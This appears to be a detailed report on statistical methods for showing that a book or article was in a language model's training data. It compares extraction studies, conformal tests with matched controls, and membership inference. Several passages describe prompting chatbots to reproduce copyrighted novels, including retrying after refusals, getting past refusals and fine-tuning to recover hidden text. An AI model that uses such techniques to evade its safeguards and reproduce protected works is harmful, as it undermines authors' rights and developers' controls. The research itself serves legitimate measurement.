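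An output of this kind may contain long accurate stretches, invented scenes and repetitions. To measure it, the researchers' software looked for runs of words that appeared in the same order in the output and the book. It joined runs with only a few differing words between them, then discarded any joined stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. The share of the book's words that remained is called near-verbatim recall. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

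| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching stretch | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Even the 4% extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, which is ample evidence that text from the book was in its training data. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4% partly reflected the procedure. Those later attempts also used more of the real book in the prompts.

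The table cannot show which model has memorised the most, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mainly report the run that extracted the most text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tried nine combinations of two settings that discourage repetition, and recall of *Harry Potter* varied considerably between them. The combination that worked best for that book was not always the best for others.

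The study is also small, covering thirteen books that predate the models' training. The researchers chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, yet most experiments produced recall of 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, two of them in copyright. None of the four models completed even the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan.

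The 100-word minimum keeps imitation out of the results. When prompted with the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote at length about a pale shape among the trees and the death of Ser Waymar, following the novel's plot and using its characters. None of it counted, so recall was zero. Such a text might still interest a copyright lawyer, but it is much weaker evidence of training data, because a model could learn the plot from reviews and fan sites.

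### RECAP and the use of hints

In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) present extraction as a tool for outsiders who cannot inspect training data. They argue that concrete evidence of what a model has memorised is relevant to regulatory compliance, and mention an author checking a single book as a practical use. However, their experiments compare models' outputs with books and research papers, not with anything a developer has disclosed.

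RECAP gives the model much more help than Ahmed and colleagues did. One language model divides a book into scenes and summarises each one. The model under test receives the summary, the chapter title, the characters' names and the scene's first sentence, and has to reproduce the scene. Another model compares the attempt with the original and describes what is missing or wrong, under instructions not to quote the book or reveal the right answer. The model under test then tries again, up to five times. The researchers also got past any refusals.

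The RECAP study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on 35 books and 20 well-known research papers. Fifteen of the books were in the public domain, 15 were bestsellers in copyright, and five were published too recently to be in the training data. The main score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more words occur in the same order in the model's output and the original, even with other words in between. On the copyrighted books, RECAP averaged 0.46, compared with 0.26 for a single attempt using a summary and 0.09 for asking the model to continue a passage.

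Two descriptions of the same scene will share many words in the same order, especially when one writer has worked from a summary of the other, so a ROUGE-L score of 0.46 does not mean that the models had memorised 46% of the text. The count of extracted passages is better evidence. Duarte and colleagues cut the outputs into 40-token pieces and accepted at most five mismatched tokens in each. They extracted about 3,000 pieces of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7, while the best earlier method found 75.

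The hints, rather than the model's memory, might have produced the matches. The five recent books provide a check, since the models received the same kind of help with them. RECAP found at most one matching piece per book and model. This is reassuring about the method as a whole, but five books are a small sample, and a court would want the same check on books that closely resemble the one in dispute.

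An individual author could afford to run RECAP. A run on the first *Harry Potter* book with DeepSeek-V3 cost about $2, against $0.07 for the simplest method. In tests on DeepSeek-V3, almost half of the scenes did not improve with feedback, and nearly all the gains on the others came in the first round. The researchers tested mainly very popular works, and they warn that their results may overstate how well the method would work for less famous ones.

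### Why the percentages are not comparable

These measures can easily mislead. For *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B had 96.3% coverage and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 95.8% recall, but the similarity is a coincidence. Coverage adds up 50-token suffixes that the model might produce once in a thousand attempts, each after a prompt from the real book. Recall measures how much of the book a chatbot actually wrote, in order and in stretches of at least 100 matching words, after seeing only the opening.

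A third way of measuring coverage yields high figures much more easily. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of specially adapted versions of three large models, reports coverage of up to 85–90% for some books. As Cooper explains, the prompts contained detailed summaries, about half as long as the original excerpts and in the same order. The researchers generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and counted any run of five words that matched text anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts would therefore produce 30,000 outputs, containing about 100 times as much text as the book. Cooper's invented example of a match is "two cups on the table", a phrase that a model could easily write without having seen the novel.

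The study also found continuous matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction. But it lists those results beside the coverage figures in its tables, so a reader may assume both are equally strong evidence. Cooper decided to publish the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the study in copyright cases.

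## When a matching passage proves inclusion

Suppose a publisher gives a model the first half of a paragraph from a novel, and the model produces the second half word for word. If the words were easy to guess or the prompt contained them, the match is not evidence about the training data. If the model learned the paragraph from a review that quoted it, the paragraph was in the training data but the rest of the novel may not have been. A tester can rule out guessing and leading prompts by running the same procedure on text that the model cannot have memorised. Quotations are harder to rule out, because the match does not show which copy of the passage the model learned from.

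### Why researchers ask for 50 tokens

Researchers usually want at least 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction. Cooper explains that every additional word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so longer matches are much less likely to occur by chance.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how much length matters. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B, and another 5,000 from Wikipedia entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage and generated the continuation with greedy decoding.

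| Length of continuation | Training passages completed exactly | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the rate at which the model completes passages it cannot have memorised, plus a tiny allowance for the limited sample size. At 10 tokens, the floor is about 24% of the 7.54% rate for training passages. Anyone who tested only training passages would have reported the whole 7.54% as memorisation. At 50 tokens, the model completed one of the 5,000 later passages, and that passage contained older text.

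Length is only a rule of thumb, though. A model can count from 1 to 100, or repeat "I love you" for a page, without having memorised any particular document. A 10-token match can be good evidence if the model gives it a far higher probability than it gives comparable text. In both cases, the tester needs to know how the model handles similar passages that were not in its training data.

### Prompts that give the text away

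"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", a study of GPT-2, counts a text as extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it. The paper notes that this definition would make any text extractable, because a prompt can simply ask the model to repeat it. Repeating a supplied text is not extraction in any useful sense, so the study used only short prompts to avoid such cases.

Cooper and colleagues instead gave the instruction to a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, using 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 later ones. The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the later ones exactly. The difference is well within sampling error, so a successful repetition is no evidence that the passage was in the training data.

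The same problem can arise in a serious method. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed using software to search for a prompt, often gibberish, that makes a model output a chosen text. If the prompt is shorter than the text, they count the text as memorised. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, after loosening the criterion for a successful prompt. A 14-token prompt produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But a 22-token prompt, which contained several words of the target text, also produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Success with this method therefore does not show that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

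### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test they call a conformal test. For the passage under test, called the candidate, the tester collects N matched controls, which are passages with the same source, format and length that were not in the training data.

Before seeing any scores, the tester fixes the model, the prompts, the scoring method and a target false-positive rate, α. This is how often the tester is willing to claim memorisation of a passage that was never in the training data. The score is usually the generation probability, but it can be anything that is higher when the model reproduces a passage more easily. The candidate's p-value is:

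p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

The tester claims memorisation if p is no greater than α. This is the same as setting a threshold at the Kth-highest control score and requiring the candidate to beat it, where:

K = α × (N + 1), rounded down to a whole number

Suppose the candidate was not in the training data and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls. Nothing then distinguishes it from the controls, so it is equally likely to take any place when the tester ranks all N + 1 scores. Its chance of landing in the top K places is K ÷ (N + 1), which is at most α. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make a false claim of inclusion less likely.

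With 999 controls and a target of 1%, K is 1% of 1,000, or 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. A candidate that beats it has at most nine controls scoring as high as it does, so its p-value is at most 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. The lowest rate the tester can certify with 999 controls is 0.1%, which requires the candidate to beat all of them. If the tester set a target of 0.05%, K would round down to zero and no candidate could pass, so a target that low requires more controls.

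The test also needs no special rule for "Repeat after me". Each passage scores 1 if the chatbot repeats it and 0 if it does not. About 70% of the controls score 1, so the tenth-highest control does too. No candidate can score higher than that, so the tester makes no claim about any passage.

Comparison with controls also offers an answer to the complaint that a plaintiff has picked the best result from many attempts. A newspaper may try 20 prompts on an article and use the highest score, provided that it does the same for every control, with prompts chosen by the same rule. The extra attempts then raise the threshold as well.

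### What the guarantee assumes

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the candidate with any of the controls would not change the probabilities of the scores. The scores can follow any distribution, but the controls must resemble the candidate in everything that affects how predictable it is. If a tester compares a formulaic romance with controls from experimental fiction, the romance may score higher simply because it is more predictable.

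The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of controls that the tester might have drawn. A particular set can produce a threshold that is too low or too high. Cooper and colleagues give a formula for how far the true false-positive rate is likely to differ from the target if the tester draws the controls independently. With 999 controls and a 1% target, the true rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible sets.

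A p-value of 1% does not mean there is a 99% chance that the passage was in the training data. If a publisher tests 10,000 passages at the 1% level and none of them was in the training data, the test will still wrongly flag about 100 on average. So if the publisher gets 150 hits, most of them could be false, and presenting the ten most striking ones to a court would be misleading.

A publisher testing many passages can use a stricter rule. The standard correction keeps the chance of any false claim across 10,000 passages at 5% or less by dividing 5% by 10,000. Meeting that threshold would take 199,999 controls. With 999 controls, the publisher could test only 50 passages.

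The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits the expected share of claims that are false. With 999 controls and 10,000 passages, a publisher limiting this share to 5% could make claims if at least 200 passages beat every control. Cooper and colleagues did not try the procedure in their experiments, but they note that it requires independent draws and a score that rarely produces ties.

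### Good controls are hard to find

Controls can be drawn from text published after the model's training data ended, but recent text often contains older text. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls included writing from before the cutoff. This matters most at the strictest setting, where a candidate has to beat every control, so a single memorised control can block almost every claim. At that setting, removing the 12 passages raised the estimated share of training passages that OLMo 2 32B had memorised from 0.44% to 3.06%.

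Contamination of this kind makes the test too cautious, but poorly matched controls can make it not cautious enough. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate would be for a model that had not trained on it, the threshold will be too low and the true false-positive rate will exceed the certified one. A developer disputing the result would therefore do better to challenge the choice of controls than to look for old text in them.

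A perfectly matched comparison text is sometimes impossible to find. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester cannot compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with new ones and would have to use other mysteries, or a wide range of English prose, and report that the comparison is looser. A publisher testing a living author's novels is in a better position and may have unpublished manuscripts by the same author. It would have to make sure it had not already put them into a chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations.

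Outsiders can use the same test on production models, for example with the longest matching run of words as the score, but the number of controls limits how low a false-positive rate they can certify. The RECAP study compared its results with five recent books. If each book counts as one control, the lowest rate that five controls can certify is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Certifying a rate of 1% would take 99 books published after the model's training.

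### Results for Wikipedia and for whole books

Greedy decoding gives each passage a score of 0 or 1, so the tester cannot adjust the threshold, whereas generation probabilities allow a much finer comparison. For the Wikipedia passages, Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, which puts the threshold at the fifth-highest control score. For 10-token continuations, the threshold was a probability of 0.95, so a passage counted only if the model was almost certain to generate it. For 50-token continuations, it was only about 1 in 112,000. The sampling rule allows only the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step, and about 90% of the longer controls contained at least one token outside that set, so the model could never have produced them.

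The researchers estimated how much the model had memorised by subtracting the certified false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold. The estimate was 1.06% for 10-token continuations and 2.64% for 50-token ones. The shorter continuations had produced ten times as many exact greedy matches but less than half as much evidence of memorisation.

A publisher is more likely to care about one book than about a random sample of passages. Cooper and colleagues therefore paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with books that the same authors published after the training data ended. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in both, and set the threshold at the highest score anywhere in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. These are the results for three of the pairs with Llama 3.1 70B:

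| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of older book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |

The fourth, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, showed effectively no memorisation.

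A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage can be evidence of inclusion, despite looking tiny, because it corresponds to an average of about 38% per token. No passage of Dan Brown's newer book reached that level once the researchers had removed quotations from older sources. Even so, the newer book's best scores are much higher than chance would give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random typing would produce a given 50-token passage about once in 10²⁵⁰ attempts. Random typing is the wrong baseline, because a good model predicts even unfamiliar prose far better than that. The evidence for inclusion depends on how much better the model predicts the suspected training text than it predicts unfamiliar prose.

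The book comparison does not provide a certified false-positive rate, because neighbouring passages share most of their words and thousands of them are therefore not thousands of independent controls. An expert witness could tell a court that most of *The Da Vinci Code* scored higher than anything in the author's later novel, but could not derive a 0.1% error rate from that result.

The thresholds also depend on which passages the researchers removed from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes *The Hunger Games* and Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. Leaving the lines from "The Raven" in would have made the threshold far too high. The researchers examined the highest-scoring passages, used Claude to search for earlier sources, and had a person verify each one before removing it. But every removal can lower the threshold and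 strengthen the case for memorisation, so the other side in a lawsuit would want to check the full list of removals.

The researchers removed nothing from the older books. If one of these books quotes a famous poem, the poem counts towards the share above the threshold, although it doesn't show whether the rest of the book was in the training data. A publisher would do well to rely on passages that are original to the book and rarely quoted.

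### Memorised but not extractable

At a thousand attempts a second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce with 95% confidence. Cooper and colleagues think it would be a misnomer to call such a passage extractable, and they propose a definition of extractable memorisation with two requirements:

- The passage scores above a threshold set with matched controls, which is the evidence that the model memorised it.
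- A fixed procedure would produce the passage within a realistic number of attempts, with a stated probability such as 95%.

The researchers use 100,000 as an example of a realistic number of attempts. To count as extractable, a passage then needs a probability of at least about 3 in 100,000 on each attempt. By this measure, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and 18.7% with up to five token edits. Beam search also recovered some passages that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts, using roughly as much computation as 20 attempts. These passages cover 1.8% of the book word for word.

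Meeting the first requirement is enough to prove that a text was in the training data. But outsiders cannot measure such tiny probabilities for most production models, so they can show inclusion only with passages the model actually produces.

### Can a model complete text it was never trained on?

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained small language models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave the models the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether they produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted these 50-token passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

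The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages, which appears to seriously undermine the use of extraction as evidence of inclusion.

But the researchers had deleted only exact copies. They checked a random selection of the passages that the new model could still complete and found a near-duplicate of every one in the remaining training data. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a chosen passage. The completion rate then fell to about 1%, and the passages the model could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively invented the missing text.

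*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of this experiment with OLMo 2 1B. Many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, so deleting one still leaves others for the model to learn from.

Cooper and colleagues reply that these near-duplicates count as training data. If a model can complete a line of the U.S. Constitution after one exact copy is removed from its training data, it has memorised the line from another copy. They make the same reply to *How much do language models memorize?*, a 2025 paper by Morris and colleagues. They read that paper as also arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence, because models can reproduce text that did not appear verbatim in their training data. In their view, neither paper removed near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen.

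The reply is convincing for the deletion experiment, and the experiment's results support it. The 25-token continuations were also only half the usual minimum length. However, Cooper and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' claim as broader than it is. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper reports a large overlap between completion and inclusion, and mainly criticises defining inclusion by searching for shared runs of tokens.

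Liu and colleagues found that language models can complete a text even when their training data does not contain the runs of tokens that a search would look for. They took three texts too recent to be in the models' original training data, including a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. They cut some versions into short overlapping pieces padded with random tokens. In others, they replaced tokens at intervals or randomly switched letters between capitals and lower case. After brief additional training on these versions, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models could complete the original texts.

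A near-duplicate rule that allows the usual five edits would miss a 50-token passage in which every fifth token is wrong, because the passage contains ten errors. A model could therefore reproduce a text that was not in its training data under a reasonable technical definition.

For disclosure, altered copies of a text are more of a problem for searches than for extraction. Nobody can make scrambled copies of an article without having the article. If a model reproduces a long passage and the developer reports finding no match in its training data, the search may have missed altered copies, such as a badly scanned book or a transcript without punctuation. An authority should ask how the developer searched before concluding that the extraction result was wrong.

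### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Xinyue Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of ignoring false positives most clearly. The study reports coverage of up to 85–90% for some books. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 additional training (fine-tuning) in turning plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Since the fine-tuning did not include those books, any memorised text from them must have come from the models' original training.

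In a critique published in September 2026, Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can make a model output memorised text. Earlier researchers had used it to extract pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. Cooper objects to the five-word matches behind the headline figure. In 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found reported coverage of 20–51% but no run of more than 20 words matching the excerpt that the model was supposed to write.

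The summaries in the prompts add to the problem, although the researchers discard any five-word run that appears in both the summary and the output. In an example Cooper invented, the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam, and a decision to go down to the marsh. If the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book contains the same words, all eight count as memorised, even though the summary supplied nearly all of them, because it never supplied five in a row.

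Cooper argues that the study needed a negative control in which the same fine-tuning, summaries and matching were applied to books published after the models' training. The coverage of those books would show how much the method produces without memorisation. Liu and colleagues ran a different comparison, fine-tuning the models on computer-generated stories instead of real books. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o's coverage was 6.3% before fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on those stories, while its longest matching run stayed at 18 words. Cooper points out that the study cannot treat 19.4% as almost nothing in this comparison while treating the same coverage as a fifth of a book in its main results.

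That experiment cannot provide the missing baseline, because *The Handmaid's Tale* was probably in the original training data, so some of the matches may be real memorisation. After the same fine-tuning on generated stories, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a 90-word run from the novel, which is hard to explain except as memorisation.

The current text of the study contains material that Cooper criticised it for leaving out, so Liu and colleagues appear to have revised it. The most useful addition is a breakdown of the coverage by length of match. For the models fine-tuned on Murakami, average coverage of the other authors' books was 48.5%:

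| Longest matching run | Share of the covered words |
|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% |

More than three-quarters of the average coverage comes from matches of fewer than ten words, which common phrasing or the summaries could plausibly explain. Runs of 50 words or more cover roughly 3% of an average book, far less than the headline figure, though some of the shorter matches are probably memorised too.

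Liu and colleagues also checked whether the summaries explain the results. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest run the model reproduced. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long runs, but it does not settle Cooper's point about the short ones, because the calculation used only the longest match for each excerpt.

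The current text also describes two controls. One compares the test books with unrelated books, and the other compares them with the outputs written for those unrelated books. It reports that chance matches fall well below the main results. Such comparisons can show how often common phrases match, but they are less suited to detecting leaks from the prompt, because the outputs for an unrelated book came from summaries of that book. The comparison with books published after training would cover both common phrases and prompt leaks.

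The criticism does not undermine the long runs. The longest run the study reports from a fine-tuned production model is more than 460 words, and for a few books, long runs cover much of the text. In GPT-4o's outputs for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more cover 68.9% of the book, and for *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* they cover 43.6% each. These figures are lower than the headline coverage for the same books, but every run included is longer than the usual minimum for extraction.

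An author who wants to show inclusion can therefore ignore the five-word coverage figure and rely on the long runs. This would also be cheaper than repeating the whole study. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or some $140 a book, mostly because the researchers generated 100 outputs for every excerpt. One output with a long enough run of the author's own words would be better evidence than thousands of five-word matches, if the author also presents the results of the same procedure on a book published after the model was trained.

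## Texts the model does not reproduce

A publisher that has extracted one novel from a chatbot will want to test the rest of its catalogue, but most of those tests will probably fail. Cooper and colleagues warn that a failed extraction is not evidence that a text was missing from the training data, because models do not memorise everything they train on and testers cannot extract everything that models memorise.

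### How often extraction misses

When a model's training data is public, a tester can measure how much of it a memorisation test misses by picking passages known to be in the data and counting how many the test fails to flag. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B completed only 0.74% of its 50-token Wikipedia training passages, so that test missed more than 99% of them. Computing exact probabilities catches more, but that test still flagged only about a third of the passages when Cooper and colleagues set a threshold that allowed a 10% false-positive rate.

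At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test flagged about 2.7% of the passages that were in the training data. Suppose a publisher initially thinks a passage of this kind is as likely to have been in the training data as not. If the test flags the passage, the probability of inclusion rises to 0.027 ÷ (0.027 + 0.001), or about 96%. If the test doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to 0.973 ÷ (0.973 + 0.999), or about 49%.

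A whole book gives the tester many more passages to try, but all of them may fail. Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* (2006) is in Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used to train Llama. Cooper and colleagues tested pairs of books on Llama 3.1 70B, and compared *Killer Instinct* with *The Oligarch's Daughter*, which Finder published in 2025. The most predictable original passage in the newer book set the probability threshold at 10⁻²⁴, and only one passage of *Killer Instinct* exceeded it. The two books' scores were otherwise almost indistinguishable.

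The test conditions were nearly ideal. The researchers had the weights and the full text, and they computed exact probabilities without any safeguard blocking them. Even so, someone who did not already know that Meta had used Books3 would have found nothing to suggest that this book was in the training data.

A tester cannot make up for a weak test simply by running it on more passages, because results for passages from the same source are not independent. If they were, and each passage from a website had a 2.7% chance of being flagged, testing 200 passages would give a 99.6% chance of at least one hit, and finding none would be strong evidence that the developer had not used the site. But memorisation is very uneven. A model may retain most of one book and almost none of another, so thousands of passages from the same book can all go unflagged. To interpret a result with no hits, the tester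 would need to know how often the model memorises that kind of text, and for most production models outsiders have no known set of training texts on which to measure this.

Models memorise some books more than others partly because of repetition. A famous novel can enter the training data through many copies, reviews and quotations, while a less famous one may be there only once. But nobody can reliably predict from a book's sales whether a model has memorised it.

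Developers add refusals and filters to production models, which change what the user sees but not the weights. GPT-4.1, for example, produced more of *Harry Potter* when Ahmed and colleagues retried after refusals. Chat training can also hide memorised text, although researchers have recovered some of it with further fine-tuning.

### What models reproduce in ordinary use

Most extraction tests use deliberate attacks to get training text out of a model. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures how often a model reproduces training text when nobody is trying to extract it. The paper calls this propensity, as distinct from capability, which is what a model can reproduce under attack.

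The researchers tested Comma, which has 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text; and the larger OLMo 3 32B. All three have public training data. For the capability test, the researchers prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents. For the propensity tests, they gave each model no prompt, a single common word, an everyday sentence, or a sentence that resembled the training data but came from a source the model had not trained on. They generated 10,000 outputs in each setting and searched the full training corpus for matches.

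Any sentence that occurred in the training corpus was first removed from the prompts. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, 826 appeared word for word in OLMo 3's training data, which again shows that a short match proves little.

Prompting with ordinary sentences drew out much less training text than prompting with the openings of real documents. The longest stretch that an output shared with the training data averaged 13–18 tokens for ordinary sentences and 25–32 for document openings. Outputs of at least 50 tokens that matched a training document from start to finish made up at most 0.03% of the outputs from ordinary sentences. For document openings, the figure was still only 0.14–0.52%, even though every opening came from a document in the training data.

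With no prompt at all, the results were quite different. In three of the four combinations of model and corpus, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did under attack, or more. For OLMo 3, average near-verbatim recall was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 under attack. Barmina and colleagues summarise such comparisons in a single score:

propensity score = result without an attack ÷ (result without an attack + result under attack)

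A score of 0.5 means the two settings reproduce equal amounts of text. OLMo 3 scores about 0.7, so a test that only used attacks would have underestimated how much it reproduces. But an author would gain little from the extra text, because most of it was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus.

The score compares two settings and does not measure how much a model has memorised. Barmina and colleagues point out that a model with a low score may still be able to generate a particular document, and say that their framework is not a compliance tool. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model almost never reproduces novels for ordinary users, and a reader would still not know which novels the model was trained on.

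Comparing the two related models also gives some idea of how much later training hides. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish. The extra training only modestly reduced long verbatim reproduction of the original corpus. If the same holds for other models, developers cannot rely on further training to erase memorised text, though testers cannot be sure of finding it.

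### What a blank result can settle

Extraction can therefore count against a developer's denial that it trained on a text, but cannot confirm the denial. If a developer says that it did not train on an article and its model reproduces 300 words of that article, with retrieval ruled out, the statement is very probably false. If the model reproduces nothing, the statement could still be false.

Failed extractions, however many, cannot show that a training-data summary is complete. If a developer published results showing that it could not extract any of 10,000 books missing from its summary, somebody would still have to check its records or search the training data to confirm that it had not used them.

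Researchers have looked for tests that would also detect training texts a model does not reproduce. Such a test would be very useful to an author like Finder, whose book could hardly be extracted at all.

### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's scores alone to infer whether a text was in its training data. Most methods start with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each true token, averaged over all the tokens. Training on a text lowers its loss, so an unusually low loss suggests the text was in the training data.

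Some text has a low loss only because it is easy to predict, so better methods compare the loss with a baseline, such as a second model's loss on the same text. The strongest methods, as Cooper and colleagues explain, involve training many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checking which group the suspect model resembles. Researchers can do this with small models, but nobody outside a large company could afford it with a modern chatbot.

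Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no such attack, existing or future, can give convincing proof against a large production model. They reason that an unusually low loss means nothing to a judge who doesn't know how often it would be that low if the developer had not used the text. An accuser therefore has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate.

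They define the test's false-positive rate with a thought experiment in which the developer has collected the text and tosses a coin before training, keeping the text on heads and removing it on tails. The rate is the share of training runs after tails in which the test would still indicate that the model was trained on the text. To measure it, the accuser would have to train models without the text, keeping everything else the same.

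Outsiders cannot retrain the model to test whether a text was in its training data, because they do not know what else was in the data or exactly how the developer trained the model. Each run could also cost as much as the original. Somebody who had all the training data would hardly need the test, because they could search the data for the text.

Accusers usually try to avoid this problem by running the test on other texts that they know the developer did not use, and counting the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues object that this measures how often the test is wrong across different texts for one model, while the rate they defined is for a single text across different training runs. In their artificial example, half of all training runs that exclude a certain text happen to give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. A test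 that accuses the developer whenever the loss is below 0.5 would be wrong about that text in half of these runs, but checking it on the other texts would turn up no false alarms.

For a closed model, this argument's points about missing data and the cost of retraining are hard to dispute. Its last step depends more on how one defines the error rate. Zhang and colleagues accept that a test can be sound if the rate is defined over the choice of text instead, provided that someone drew the text at random from a known set and that the draw did not affect the rest of the training data. The odd text in their example would then cause a false accusation only if it happened to be the one drawn.

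The conformal test uses similar reasoning, and Cooper and colleagues themselves classify it as a kind of membership inference. The main question is therefore whether a tester can find comparison texts that differ from the suspect text only in not having been used for training.

### Why later text is a poor control for faint signals

Texts published after the model's training data ended are an obvious but imperfect comparison. A newspaper trying to prove that a developer used its 2016 articles can compare them with this year's, which the developer cannot have used. But this year's articles mention new people and events and cover different topics, so a model may well predict the old ones better even if it never trained on them. In several published evaluations, researchers could separate the supposed training texts from the later ones without using the model.

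One remedy is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study that did this for the OpenLLaMA model, whose cutoff was February 2023, using research papers published in the month before and the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart, so the difference in dates no longer revealed whether a paper was in the training data.

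But the method then only works for texts published in the last few weeks before the cutoff. Some of those may not be in the data, because a developer may have collected papers months before it collected its last web pages. Recent texts are also less likely to have many copies on the web, so they are among the hardest to detect. The official cutoff may also be wrong, in which case a supposed control might be a training text. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of GPT-4's training data came from after the stated date.

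Cooper and colleagues still use later text as a control for extraction, though they concede that the match can never be perfect. This is easier to defend than using later text as a control for membership inference, mainly because the effect is larger. Membership inference often depends on a slight drop in loss, which a change of topic can also cause. In Cooper and colleagues' comparison of Dan Brown's novels, more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* scored at least 100,000 times higher than the highest-scoring original passage in the newer book.

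Over 50 tokens, that factor amounts to a probability about 26% higher for each token, so it is a little less overwhelming than it sounds. A difference in style might produce a gap like that in a few passages, but this explanation is much less plausible for half a book when the comparison is with the most predictable passage in the other book.

If older thrillers were simply easier for Llama to predict than recent ones, Finder's 2006 novel *Killer Instinct* should have outscored his 2025 novel, but it did not. This is some evidence that age alone does not produce the large gaps, although one pair of books cannot settle the question for other authors and genres.

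Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as sound evidence, for a different reason. They treat it as a test of whether the model picks the true continuation out of all the plausible ones, and offer a rough bound:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

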